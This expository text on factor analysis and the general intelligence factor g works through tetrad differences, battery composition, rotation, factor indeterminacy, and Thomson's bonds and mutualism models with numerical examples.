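Suppose three tests of vocabulary and reading each load 0.6 on g and 0.6 on a verbal factor that is independent of g. Any two of them correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. An analyst who has only these tests will extract one factor, on which each test loads √0.72 = 0.85. That factor is an equal mixture of g and the verbal factor, so half its variance is verbal. The analyst cannot detect this from the three correlations, because a tetrad requires four tests.

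If the analyst now adds a test of figures and patterns that loads 0.6 on g and not at all on the verbal factor, it correlates at 0.36 with each verbal test. Every tetrad difference is 0.72 × 0.36 − 0.72 × 0.36 = 0, so the equation holds exactly, yet the factor is still half verbal. The new test loads only 0.42 on this factor, although it loads 0.6 on g. The mistake shows up only when the analyst adds a second non-verbal test of the same kind. The loadings of 0.42 imply a correlation of 0.18 between the two non-verbal tests, but the actual correlation is 0.36.

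The table gives the loadings for four batteries built from such tests. No single factor fits the battery of six, so its loadings are those that reproduce the correlations with the smallest squared errors. Every test loads 0.60 on g itself.

| Battery | Loading of verbal tests | Loading of other tests | Does one factor fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 verbal | 0.85 | – | Yes, but there is no tetrad to check |
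| 3 verbal, 1 other | 0.85 | 0.42 | Yes, exactly |
| 3 verbal, 3 others | 0.82 | 0.49 | No |
| 1 verbal, 3 others | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes, exactly |

Only the last battery gives the right loadings, because the verbal factor occurs in just one of its tests and so counts as part of that test's specific factor. As Spearman pointed out, any element of a specific factor becomes a group factor once the set includes another test containing it. Including equal numbers of verbal and other tests does not solve the problem if the other tests have nothing comparable in common.

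Something similar happens with real tests. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) reviews work by Floyd and colleagues (2009), who inserted the same few tests into many different batteries to see whether their loadings changed. Of the tests that made up those batteries, 43 per cent measured verbal knowledge or reading and writing. The inserted test of verbal comprehension had much higher loadings than the other inserted tests, and in many cases its loading was 1 or more.

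A test's loading depends partly, but not entirely, on the other tests in the battery. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which Thorndike placed each of 17 tests in six different batteries of eight. Correlations between the loadings from different batteries ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. Tests with high loadings in one battery therefore tended to have high loadings in another, though the loadings shifted a good deal.

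Thomson argued that g depends on the choice of tests to the point that any three tests define "a" g, provided that their correlations are positive and none is smaller than the product of the other two. The experimenter can then look for further tests that keep the tetrad differences at zero. Starting from a different set of three may lead to a different g, even if two of the tests are the same. Suppose that tests A and B load 0.8 and 0.6 on the factor of one battery, and 0.6 and 0.8 on the factor of another. They correlate at 0.48 in both batteries, and each battery can satisfy the tetrad equation perfectly, but the two factors are different. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either factor. Thomson left it to the psychologist to study the tests, choose between the factors and decide whether the chosen one deserved a name.

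### The general factor's share of a total score

Most users of a battery work with a total score, so they need to know how much of its variance comes from the general factor. Psychometricians call this proportion omega hierarchical and calculate it by squaring the sum of the tests' loadings on the general factor, then dividing by the variance of the total score.

For the three verbal tests, the loadings on g sum to 1.8, which squared is 3.24. The variance of the total score is the sum of all the entries in the correlation table, including a 1 for each test with itself, which is 3 + 6 × 0.72 = 7.32. Omega hierarchical is g's share of this variance, 3.24 / 7.32 = 0.44. The verbal factor accounts for another 0.44, and the rest is specific variance and error. In the battery of six, g accounts for 0.68 of the variance and the verbal factor for 0.17.

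The formula uses loadings on the general factor alone, which cannot be estimated from the three verbal tests. An analyst who used their loadings of 0.85 would get 0.89, twice the correct figure. Omega hierarchical is therefore useful only when the battery is varied enough to separate the general factor from the group factors.

### Keeping the tests that agree

Test makers can also shape a factor unintentionally by keeping only the tests that correlate best with the rest. Some called this practice the "principle of coherence", and Spearman compared it to weeding a wheat sample.

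Applying the principle to the battery of six can make the total a worse measure of g. Each verbal test has an average correlation of 0.50 with the other five tests, and each of the others has an average of 0.36. A test maker who keeps the three with the highest averages will keep the verbal tests. The average correlation in the battery then rises from 0.43 to 0.72, but g's share of the total falls from 0.68 to 0.44. If the test maker cites the high correlations as evidence that intelligence is a single thing, the argument is circular, because the selection produced the high correlations.

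Spearman's own selection rule was that a battery should include tests of memory, imagination or motor ability if they correlated highly enough with g. This is reasonable for someone who has already established g and wants to measure it efficiently, just as an engineer picks the thermometers that respond best to temperature. But the rule doesn't support the claim that g is common to all abilities, because it excludes the tests that could count against that claim.

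The same applies to removing tests that break the tetrad equation. Thomson reports that researchers usually "purified" a battery until the tetrad differences were small enough. He thought this proved only that one can assemble a battery with a single common factor, but that the result still mattered because not every battery can be explained this way. Researchers had started from tests that psychologists agreed had only intelligence in common, and had built a battery of about twenty without breaking the equation, apart from some blemishes that they corrected mathematically. Thomson regarded this as the main evidence for a factor of general intelligence and noted that it depended on psychologists' judgment of the tests as well as on the arithmetic.

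Defining a factor by agreement gives less weight to a dissenter, who may be right. Thomson describes an analysis by the British psychologist Cyril Burt of the marks that six examiners independently gave to fifteen candidates' Latin papers. Burt treated the examiners as tests and calculated how strongly each one's marks reflected the factor common to all six. The figures ranged from 0.95 down to 0.72. The examiner at 0.72 should have the least weight in an estimate of the common factor. Thomson warned, however, that the odd one out might be the only artist on a committee judging pictures. The correlations show which examiner disagrees with the others, but someone has to look at the papers to find out who is right.

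### Thurstone's rotation argument

Louis Thurstone, whose book *The Vectors of Mind* appeared in 1935, preferred internal criteria to outside ratings but disputed that such criteria had to lead to a general factor. According to the mathematics magazine Parabola (2024), he believed that scores on different tests depend to different degrees on several underlying factors, which he regarded as more fundamental than the scores. When there is more than one common factor, the correlations between tests do not determine what the factors are.

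Suppose that, among two verbal and two spatial tests, tests of the same kind correlate at 0.68 and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.32. If there are two independent factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. Both of the following descriptions then reproduce the correlations exactly.

| | General | Contrast | Verbal | Spatial |
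|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Each spatial test | 0.71 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the general and contrast factors, a verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.32. With the verbal and spatial factors, they correlate at 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32. The two descriptions differ only by a rotation. If each test is a point whose coordinates are its two loadings, turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates but does not move the points.

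Since every rotation fits equally well, Thurstone needed another reason to choose one. He looked for the rotation in which each test has sizeable loadings on only a few factors and near-zero loadings on the rest, which he called simple structure. A general factor extracted first is an average of whatever tests are present, so adding ten spatial tests would pull it towards spatial ability. Factors that follow distinct clusters of tests should move much less. Thurstone also disliked factors such as the contrast above, where people with more of the factor do worse on half the tests. According to Thomson, he considered anything more than occasional negative loadings contrary to psychological expectation.

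The structure becomes simpler still if the factors may correlate. Each verbal test then loads 0.82 on a verbal factor and zero on a spatial one, each spatial test does the reverse, and the two factors correlate at 0.47. Neither factor is general, but their correlation needs an explanation, and one can posit a second-order factor common to both. Thurstone and Thurstone (1941), in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, followed their analysis of sixty tests with a section on a possible second-order general factor. Rotation can therefore move a general factor to a higher level, but it cannot remove the positive correlations between verbal and spatial tests that led people to posit one.

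The apparent size of the general factor depends on the level at which it appears. The general factor in the table accounts for 86 per cent of the variance of the four tests' total. A second-order factor on which the verbal and spatial factors load equally accounts for only 55 per cent, because it leaves out what only the verbal tests share and what only the spatial tests share. Both models fit perfectly, so the correlations do not determine which figure is correct. The second-order figure is appropriate if the general factor is meant to contain only what verbal and spatial tests have in common.

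### Agreement between batteries

The best reply to these objections is to extract the general factor from several different batteries and compare the results. If g were only a product of test selection, independently developed batteries should often produce different factors.

Earlier comparisons were often less demanding than they looked. Ree and Earles (1991) extracted general factors from the same tests by several methods and found that people's scores on these factors correlated at between 0.930 and 0.999. Johnson and colleagues point out that this follows from a theorem Wilks published in 1938. When many variables all correlate positively, any two positively weighted sums of them will correlate at nearly 1. Such agreement is therefore little evidence that a new set of tests would produce the same factor.

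For their own study, Johnson and colleagues used 436 adults from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which included twins, their spouses and other relatives. The participants were 18 to 79 years old and came from several countries. Over six days they took 42 tests from three batteries:

- The Comprehensive Ability Battery supplied 14 short tests, including inductive reasoning, spelling and the interpretation of proverbs.
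- The Hawaii Battery and its additions supplied 17, with more emphasis on shapes, patterns and non-verbal reasoning.
- The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale supplied 11, most of which ask for free responses instead of a choice among printed answers.

No test appeared in more than one of the three batteries. For each battery, the researchers fitted group factors to the tests and then a second-order g to the group factors. The three g factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced them with a single g for all three batteries, the model did not fit significantly worse. Allowing tests to load on factors from other batteries did not lower the correlations, which makes it less likely that the model's restrictions had created the agreement.

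These are correlations between estimated factors, and they exclude error and whatever is specific to particular tests. People's total scores on the three batteries would correlate less strongly. In this respect the calculation resembles Spearman's earlier one, which gave a ratio of 1 between gradings and sensory tests, but it uses far more people and tests and explicitly accounts for group factors.

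General factors from narrow batteries correlate less strongly with those from other batteries. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the comparison with five batteries. Major notes that the g from one of them, a four-subtest version of the Cattell Culture Fair Test, had correlations as low as 0.77 with the g factors from the others. Johnson and colleagues attributed this to the battery's narrow content, since all four subtests were matrix reasoning tasks, and suggested that measuring g probably requires both verbal and figural content. Similarly, among the invented tests, a factor from three verbal tests would correlate at 0.71 with a factor from three non-verbal tests that have only g in common.

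Major also objects that many researchers extract g less carefully than the Minnesota researchers did. In a survey of published work that he cites, 27 of 55 exploratory analyses took the first principal component as the general factor. Major drew random batteries of two, four and eight tests from the Minnesota data and concluded that general factors from small batteries without group factors are not accurate enough for theoretical research. The agreement found in 2004 therefore supports a g extracted from a large, varied battery, but not one extracted from four similar tests.

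The results make it hard to argue that g is an accident of one test maker's choices, but they do not rule out influences common to all the test makers. The developers of the three batteries all set out to cover a wide range of mental abilities, so they may have had similar ideas of what counts as a mental ability. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgment because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. That choice was sensible, but it depended on some idea of what cognitive ability is.

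Agreement between batteries also does not show what the common factor is. Three batteries of purely verbal tests like those above would produce factors that correlate at exactly 1, and all three factors would be half verbal. Using varied batteries rules out a purely verbal factor, but not something that affects performance on every test, such as persistence or familiarity with being tested. Johnson and colleagues describe their result as evidence for a common component of general intelligence, but add that it does not address how strongly that component is associated with life outcomes or what its biological basis might be.

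The tests with the highest loadings do not settle the name either, because individual tests and group factors can suggest different names. In the Minnesota data, the highest loading was 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree, followed by the three vocabulary tests at 0.81 or 0.82. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract figures that many psychologists believe has the highest loading of all, loaded at 0.67, although the researchers gave it in a modified form. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Just 1 g"?*, describe a paradox in which tests of acquired knowledge often have the highest loadings among individual tests, but the group factor closest to g is often fluid ability, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In the Minnesota study, the group factor closest to g was numerical reasoning in the Comprehensive Ability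 Battery, pattern recognition in the Hawaii Battery and verbal comprehension in the Wechsler scale, even though the three g factors were almost perfectly correlated.

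## How far the test scores determine the factor

To compare a general factor with something outside the battery, such as a teacher's grades or later success at work, a researcher has to consider how much of the factor each person has. The test scores only partly determine this. Even if one factor fits perfectly, and the researcher knows the exact loadings and has tested an unlimited number of people, many different sets of factor values agree equally well with the scores. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy.

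### More unknowns than scores

Suppose that four tests each load 0.7 on a single factor, so any two of them correlate at 0.49, and that a pupil scores exactly one standard deviation above the mean on all four. The one-factor model then gives the same equation for each test, with a separate remainder each time:

1.0 = (0.7 × g) + remainder

If the pupil's g is 1.0, each remainder is 0.30. If g is 0.5, each remainder is 0.65, and if g is 1.4, each is 0.02. There are four equations but five unknowns (g and the four remainders), so the pupil's own scores cannot determine which value of g is correct.

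The rest of the group's scores narrow the choice. Over the whole group, g must have a variance of 1 and no correlation with any remainder, and the remainders must not correlate with one another. From these requirements a researcher can work out which weighted sum of the tests correlates best with g. Here it is 0.283 times the sum of the four scores, which gives the pupil an estimated g of 1.13. This best estimate correlates with g at 0.89, but its variance is only 0.79. The missing 0.21 has to come from somewhere else:

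g = best estimate + free part

The free part has a variance of 0.21 and no correlation with any of the tests. The model requires nothing else of it, so it can consist of random numbers. Suppose a researcher draws a random number for each pupil, scales the numbers to a variance of 0.21 and adds them to the best estimates. The new variable has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.7 with every test. Subtracting 0.7 times its value from each score leaves four remainders that are uncorrelated with it and with one another. It therefore meets every requirement for being g. Different random numbers would produce another variable that meets them all, but with different pupils near the top.

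The philosopher Kent Johnson (2014) proves in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* that no weighted sum of the tests can be their common factor, as long as every test has some remainder. We therefore cannot drop the free part and call the best estimate g. The best estimate, rescaled to a variance of 1, correlates at 0.79 with each test. If it were the common factor, the tests would correlate at 0.62 with each other instead of the actual 0.49. For four tests with equal loadings, this estimate is also the first principal component.

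Indeterminacy differs from the rotation problem that Thurstone raised, because with one factor there is nothing to rotate. It also differs from sampling error, because testing more pupils makes the loadings more accurate but adds five unknowns for every four scores.

### Wilson's objection

In a 1928 review of *The Abilities of Man*, the American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson argued that more than one constructed variable could serve as Spearman's g. According to *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2014), Spearman proposed to remove this indeterminacy by adding a single test whose variance is entirely due to the common factor. Wilson answered that in that case "we may throw away all our scaffolding" and identify the factor with the test. In Spearman's invented table, for example, a person's g would be their score on Opposites.

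Peeters (2026) reports in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that Piaggio, in the 1930s, divided g into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. In 1955, Louis Guttman extended the analysis to several correlated factors and introduced a numerical index of indeterminacy. The debate had little effect on practice. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels*, reports that psychologists stopped paying attention to it while multiple factor analysis was becoming popular. Schönemann and Wang helped to revive it in 1972, and Steiger found strong parallels between the old arguments and the new ones. Peeters thinks many researchers still misunderstand the issue, for example by assuming they can ignore it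 if they never calculate factor scores.

### How far apart two factors can be

For a one-factor model, the size of the problem depends only on the loadings. Write λ for a test's loading. The test's contribution is λ², the factor's share of its variance, divided by the remaining 1 − λ², and S is the sum of the contributions:

S = sum of λ² / (1 − λ²)

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

Here ρ is the correlation between the factor and its best estimate. Each of the four tests contributes 0.49 / 0.51 = 0.96, so the sum S is 3.84 and ρ² is 3.84 / 4.84 = 0.79.

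Guttman's index is the lowest possible correlation between two variables that both qualify as the factor. They differ most when they have the same best estimate and exactly opposite free parts, so that wherever one adds 0.3 to a pupil's estimate, the other subtracts 0.3. The shared estimate contributes ρ² to the correlation between them, and the opposite free parts take away 1 − ρ²:

minimum correlation = ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

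For the four tests, the minimum correlation between two versions of the factor is 0.59. Two variables can therefore each fit the model perfectly, with the same loadings, but share only about a third of their variance. Johnson works through a similar battery with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The minimum correlation there is 0.48, so one version of the factor may predict as little as 23 per cent of the variance of another.

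Peeters describes the possibilities geometrically. If each variable is an arrow of length 1, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. All the variables that qualify as the factor lie at the same angle from the best estimate, so they form a cone around it. For the four tests the angle is 27 degrees, so two arrows on opposite sides of the cone are 54 degrees apart. When ρ² is 0.5, arrows on opposite sides are at right angles, so two versions of the factor can be uncorrelated with each other even though the best estimate correlates at 0.71 with both.

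Spearman's own data determine the factor better than this. The six measures from the 22 boys with music lessons have loadings from 0.65 to 0.96, which give a ρ² of 0.95 and a minimum of 0.90. Classics alone contributes more than half of S, and without it the minimum falls to 0.78. These figures are rough because the group is so small, but they show how much a factor's determinacy can depend on one test that is nearly identical to it.

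### The correlation with an outside criterion

Indeterminacy also affects external validation. Suppose that the criterion is supervisors' ratings of people's work, that it correlates at 0.5 with the best estimate from the four tests, and that it is related to the tests only through that estimate. Each test then correlates with the ratings at 0.39. All of this is observable. The correlation between the ratings and the factor itself is not, because it has two parts:

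- Through the best estimate, the ratings and the factor correlate at 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.445.
- The factor also has its free part, with a variance of 0.206, and the ratings have a part that is unrelated to the tests, with a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If these two parts correlate at r, they add √0.206 × √0.75 × r, or about 0.39 × r.

The tests give no information about r, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between the factor and the ratings can therefore be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.84. The table shows four possibilities. In each, every test correlates with the ratings at 0.39, so the data look the same.

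| Correlation of the ratings with the factor | Correlation of the ratings with each test's remainder |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.84 | −0.27 |

A researcher would normally report 0.56, the observed 0.5 divided by 0.89. This is the correction for attenuation again, with the remainders treated as error, and it is right only if the ratings are unrelated to all four remainders. Random error meets this condition, but a remainder also contains reliable skill specific to its test, which may well matter at work. If one of the tests is arithmetic and the job involves handling money, arithmetic skill unrelated to g could improve the ratings.

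We can't safely assume that mental tests meet this condition. Around 2000, many psychologists thought that specific abilities predicted little beyond g. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* reports that this consensus has shifted because studies have found specific abilities that predict real outcomes beyond g.

The top of the range is hard to believe, because it requires people with more of each specific skill to get worse ratings. If one rules out such negative relations, the range becomes 0.05 to 0.56, and the usual estimate is at the top of it instead of in the middle. The range also narrows if the ratings contain random error, since that error can't be related to anyone's g. If error makes up 40 per cent of the variance of the ratings, the full range is 0.18 to 0.71.

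Adding the ratings to the battery as a fifth test would not help. The tetrad equation would hold exactly, and the ratings would have a loading of 0.56. This would show that some variable can account for all five measures, but not that this variable is the factor the researcher began with. Someone who only wants to predict ratings from test scores can ignore this problem, because the observed correlation of 0.5 doesn't depend on it. The problem arises for someone who gives a figure for how strongly g itself is related to success at work.

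### An endless supply of tests

McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, reports that Spearman also answered Wilson by appealing to an infinite domain of tests, and develops the idea into a general defence of common factors. A behaviour domain is the set of all possible items of a given kind, and any real test contains only a few of them. If the domain has infinitely many items and they all fit one factor, the part of the factor that the test scores leave undetermined shrinks to zero as the test gets longer. A person's value on the factor is then the score they would get on an infinitely long test. Nobody can observe this score, but it is a single definite quantity, and a short test estimates it with error.

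McDonald contrasted this with the view that a common factor is an omitted cause, a single measurable variable that has not yet been identified. On that view, indeterminacy is a serious worry, because researchers might find two variables that have the same correlations with the tests but hardly correlate with each other. McDonald knew of no case in which anyone claimed to have discovered such a variable, and he argued that test makers do not work as if they were looking for one, since they lengthen a questionnaire by writing another item of the same kind.

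His example is anxiety. A researcher who thought anxiety simply was muscle tension might add the item "I need a massage". But people with quadriplegia can report severe anxiety, so the researcher might decide the real cause is some activity in the cortex. Respondents can't report on their cortex, so the new theory doesn't help the researcher choose what to ask next. The test maker can still write another item because they understand what the existing items have in common.

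If McDonald is right, the description of the domain determines the factor's name as well as its identity. The factor of a set of anxiety items is anxiety because the researcher wrote them all about anxiety. This works best for narrow attributes with clear boundaries. The domain for general intelligence would have to contain every possible test of intelligence, and deciding which tests belong in it requires the kind of judgment that the factor was supposed to replace.

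Even a clear starting point can lead to more than one domain. Mulaik and McDonald (1978) proved in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* that the same few tests can belong to more than one infinite series. Each series determines a factor uniquely, but the factors can differ. McDonald uses a case from Thomson to illustrate how this could begin. Two new tests each fit the original battery when added separately, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. If they had only the factor in common, they would correlate at 0.32. But the separate analyses allow any correlation from −0.23 to 0.87, so only an analysis that includes both new tests can reveal a conflict.

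How much this matters depends on whether real tests ever diverge in this way. McDonald imagined extending an anxiety questionnaire with either items about feeling anxious when alone or items about feeling anxious in a crowd. Both sets would measure anxiety, but they would also pick up extraversion, in opposite directions. Analyzing the individual items would reveal this extra factor. McDonald could not see how to design two sets of items that differed as much as Guttman's formula allows, and he left this as a challenge to other researchers.

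McDonald also acknowledged limits to his defence. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies would soon run out of items because there are only nine symphonies, while Haydn's 104 might be enough to treat the domain as infinite. Vocabulary and arithmetic supply practically endless items, but each domain as a whole contains more than one factor. McDonald wanted test makers to ask whether a large enough domain exists for the attribute they are measuring, and to accept that it may not.

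### Uncertain values or rival factors

Another response is to treat indeterminacy as measurement uncertainty and report a range with each estimate. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that indeterminacy means only that a person's test scores are compatible with a range of values on the factor. The pupil in the example has an estimated g of 1.13, and the free part has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the free part is normally distributed, there is a 95 per cent chance that the pupil's g is between 0.24 and 2.02.

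Ward shows that the true scores of classical test theory are indeterminate in the same sense, and that the minimum correlation between equivalent factors is a lower-bound estimate of reliability. For the four tests, this minimum is 0.59, which is below the total score's reliability of 0.79 if the remainders count as error. So a researcher who is willing to use true scores has no special reason to object to common factors.

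Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty, but denies that doing so solves the problem. The best estimate still has too little variance to be the factor, and the alternatives can rank people very differently. Johnson adds that the range depends on an assumption, because the scores do not determine how the free part is distributed. Without assuming a normal distribution, one can guarantee only that at least 95 per cent of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For the four tests, this widens the margin from about 0.9 to about 2.0 on either side of the estimate.

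The shape of the factor's distribution can itself matter. Johnson compares two versions of the same factor, one with a symmetrical free part and one with a strongly skewed free part. Only the skewed version suggests that a small group of people have an exceptional amount of the ability. Both versions reproduce every test score exactly, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer either.

Johnson regards this as an unusually precise example of underdetermination, in which rival theories imply the same observations. The philosopher John Norton has argued that such rivals differ only in superfluous structure, which represents nothing real. Johnson replies that the free part of the factor is needed to account for the correlations among the tests. Researchers must therefore choose between a weighted sum of the scores, which they can calculate exactly but which doesn't explain the correlations, and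 a common factor that explains them but has no unique values. The weighted sum is enough for prediction, but anyone who believes that a single real quantity produces the scores must hold that one version of the factor is the true one, even though the scores do not determine which.

### What a large battery fixes

The formula for ρ² reflects both remedies from the 1920s and 1930s. S becomes infinite if a single loading reaches 1, and grows without limit as tests are added, provided their loadings do not approach zero. The table shows how quickly the problem shrinks. Its last column gives the possible correlations between the factor and a criterion that correlates at 0.5 with the best estimate of the factor and is related to the tests only through that estimate.

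| Battery | ρ² | Minimum correlation between two versions of the factor | Possible correlations with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tests loading 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.19 to 0.94 |
| 4 tests loading 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.05 to 0.84 |
| 12 tests loading 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| 12 tests loading 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| 100 tests loading 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.34 to 0.64 |

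The twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study had an average correlation of 0.79, which is what twelve tests would have if each loaded 0.89 on a single factor. If one factor accounted for all of the correlations, the models' scores would determine it almost completely, and any two versions of it would rank the models almost identically. The factor's correlation with an outside criterion would still be somewhat uncertain. Peeters concludes that the factor model suits data with very many variables but may not suit traditional psychological questionnaires.

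These figures assume that the tests share only the one factor. If some tests also share a group factor, adding more tests of that kind does little to determine g. In the earlier battery of three verbal tests and three others, all loading 0.6 on g, the best possible estimate of g has a ρ² of 0.71. Adding an unlimited number of verbal tests would raise it only to 0.73, because the verbal factor never averages out.

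A factor that the scores determine almost completely can still have the wrong name. Suppose a battery consists only of twelve of these verbal tests. Their common factor has a ρ² of 0.97, and any two versions of it correlate at 0.94 or more. Wilson's remark about scaffolding applies here too, since the average of the twelve scores could replace the factor with hardly any loss. But the factor is half verbal, and the average correlates with g at only 0.70.

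## Different causes that produce a general factor

A single factor can fit perfectly even when the tests have no skill common to all of them. Suppose that four tests draw on six unrelated skills, and each skill is used by a different pair of tests. Each test then uses three skills and shares one with each of the other tests. If the skills count equally, every correlation is 1/3, every tetrad difference is zero, and a single factor with loadings of 0.58 reproduces the correlations exactly, even though no skill is used in more than two tests.

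Psychologists have described several mechanisms in detail that could produce a general factor without a single cause. Thomson proposed the oldest of these in 1916.

### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson began with experiments on dice and later wrote of "bonds" in the mind. He described a bond as "some very simple aspect of the causal background" (quoted in Tredoux, 2025, *A gaggle of g's*), and allowed that some bonds might be inherited and others learned. In his model, each test draws on a random share of one large pool of bonds, and a "richer" test draws on a larger share.

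Suppose that the pool has 10,000 bonds, whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and that a score is the total strength of the bonds a test uses. One test uses 64 per cent of the pool and another uses 36 per cent. By chance, the second test should include about 36 per cent of the first test's 6,400 bonds, or 2,304. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

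2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48

A general factor can appear even when each test draws on a random sample of many independent elements, called bonds. If two tests sample 64% and 36% of the same pool of bonds, their expected correlation is 0.48, the same as in a one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. Each test's loading is the square root of its share of the pool, and the tetrad equation holds apart from chance variation in how much the samples overlap. This variation typically moves the correlation by about 0.005 with 10,000 bonds and about 0.05 with 100, so the one-factor model fits closely only if the pool is large.

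The total strength of all the bonds in this model does behave like g. It correlates at 0.8 with the first test and 0.6 with the second, and it accounts for the correlation between them. However, a change in the total has no fixed effect on the scores, because strengthening a single bond would improve scores only on the tests that use it.

Spearman replied in 1927 that even if chance did produce the pattern, his equations would not change "by a hair's breadth". At most, g would turn out to be the product of many elements. That is a view about g's nature, which his definition by site had left open. With this reply, Spearman could still claim that one factor fits the scores, but he could no longer infer a single cause from that fit.

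He also thought it was a conclusive objection that if everyone had a fair throw of the dice for each of very many elements, people's totals would be nearly equal, whereas real people plainly differ. The arithmetic is right but doesn't damage the model. If each person has an even chance of possessing each of 10,000 bonds, the totals average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. These differences are small compared with the total, but their absolute size doesn't affect a correlation. Thomson answered that people might also differ in the average number or quality of their bonds. Tredoux calls this hand-waving, and the concession weakens Thomson's case, because if some people have better bonds throughout the pool, something general lies behind the bonds.

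Tredoux defends Spearman mainly by questioning how much chance explains in Thomson's model. Thomson claimed that the laws of probability alone push tetrad differences towards zero. But this also requires a pool of elements, or "bonds", that can help with any test, and tests that draw on fixed shares of it. If verbal tests drew on one pool and spatial tests on another, the correlations between them would be zero, even with random sampling. Tredoux concludes that each bond is a small piece of general ability and that Thomson had restated Spearman's theory in terms of these pieces.

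The criticism of "chance alone" is correct, but the conclusion goes too far, because the two theories imply different outcomes if something changed. Thomson insisted that he meant more than that g was composite. He thought the causes behind factors formed "an inextricable tangle".

Correlations cannot settle this dispute. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, presented a modern version of the model and concluded that no statistical method could distinguish it from Spearman's. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, then showed how to fit the bonds model and use it to estimate a person's ability from test scores. They stress that the two models fit equally well but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

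A notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests using people's error-free scores to distinguish common factors from Thomson's bonds. If there are fewer factors than tests, these scores should lie on a line or plane within the space of possible scores, whereas a large pool of bonds imposes no such limit. This method would not distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's own theory, because Spearman's specific factors contain reliable skill as well as error, and that skill would also scatter the scores away from the line.

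*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists other evidence against the sampling model, raised by Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who defended g. If loadings depend on how much of the pool a test uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Tests that look alike should also overlap more, and so correlate more highly, than tests that look different. But repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some apparently unrelated tests, such as visual and memory scanning, correlate highly.

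### Mutualism

van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water also tend to have more species of plants and fish, a biologist would not have to posit a general lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

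The model adapts an equation from population biology. Write xᵢ for the level of ability i at a given time:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the speed at which the ability is growing. In the first term on the right, aᵢ sets the rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach by itself, perhaps because of some biological constraint. The second term adds the help from every other ability j, and the weight Mᵢⱼ sets how much ability j helps ability i. The limits differ from person to person, but the weights are the same for everyone. Growth stops when

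xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it receives. Neither the starting level nor the growth rate affects where it ends.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. They drew all the limits independently, so nothing general was built into anyone. With every weight at zero, the adult abilities were uncorrelated. With every weight at 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The final equation shows why. With these weights, it works out to

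xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every ability depends on the same sum, so any two abilities have a correlation of 0.51. One person may have a high sum because of an exceptional memory, another because of exceptional language, and a third because no limit is especially low. Under the ordinary g explanation, all three would have more of the same underlying trait.

Another simulation removed the mutual help and gave the limits a correlation of 0.5, as an advocate of g would expect. The resulting correlations looked almost the same. When all the weights are equal, the mutualism model is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. Some other versions, such as one in which the abilities help one another around a circle, match no factor model.

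Uneven weights can also produce group factors. The researchers divided the abilities into four groups, with weights of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. Models with up to three factors did not fit, but a model with four correlated factors and a general factor above them fitted well.

A high loading does not show that an ability is a source of the others, although loadings are commonly interpreted this way. The researchers used the model to simulate one ability that strongly helped all the others, then reversed the weights so that all the others strongly helped it. That ability had the highest loading in both cases.

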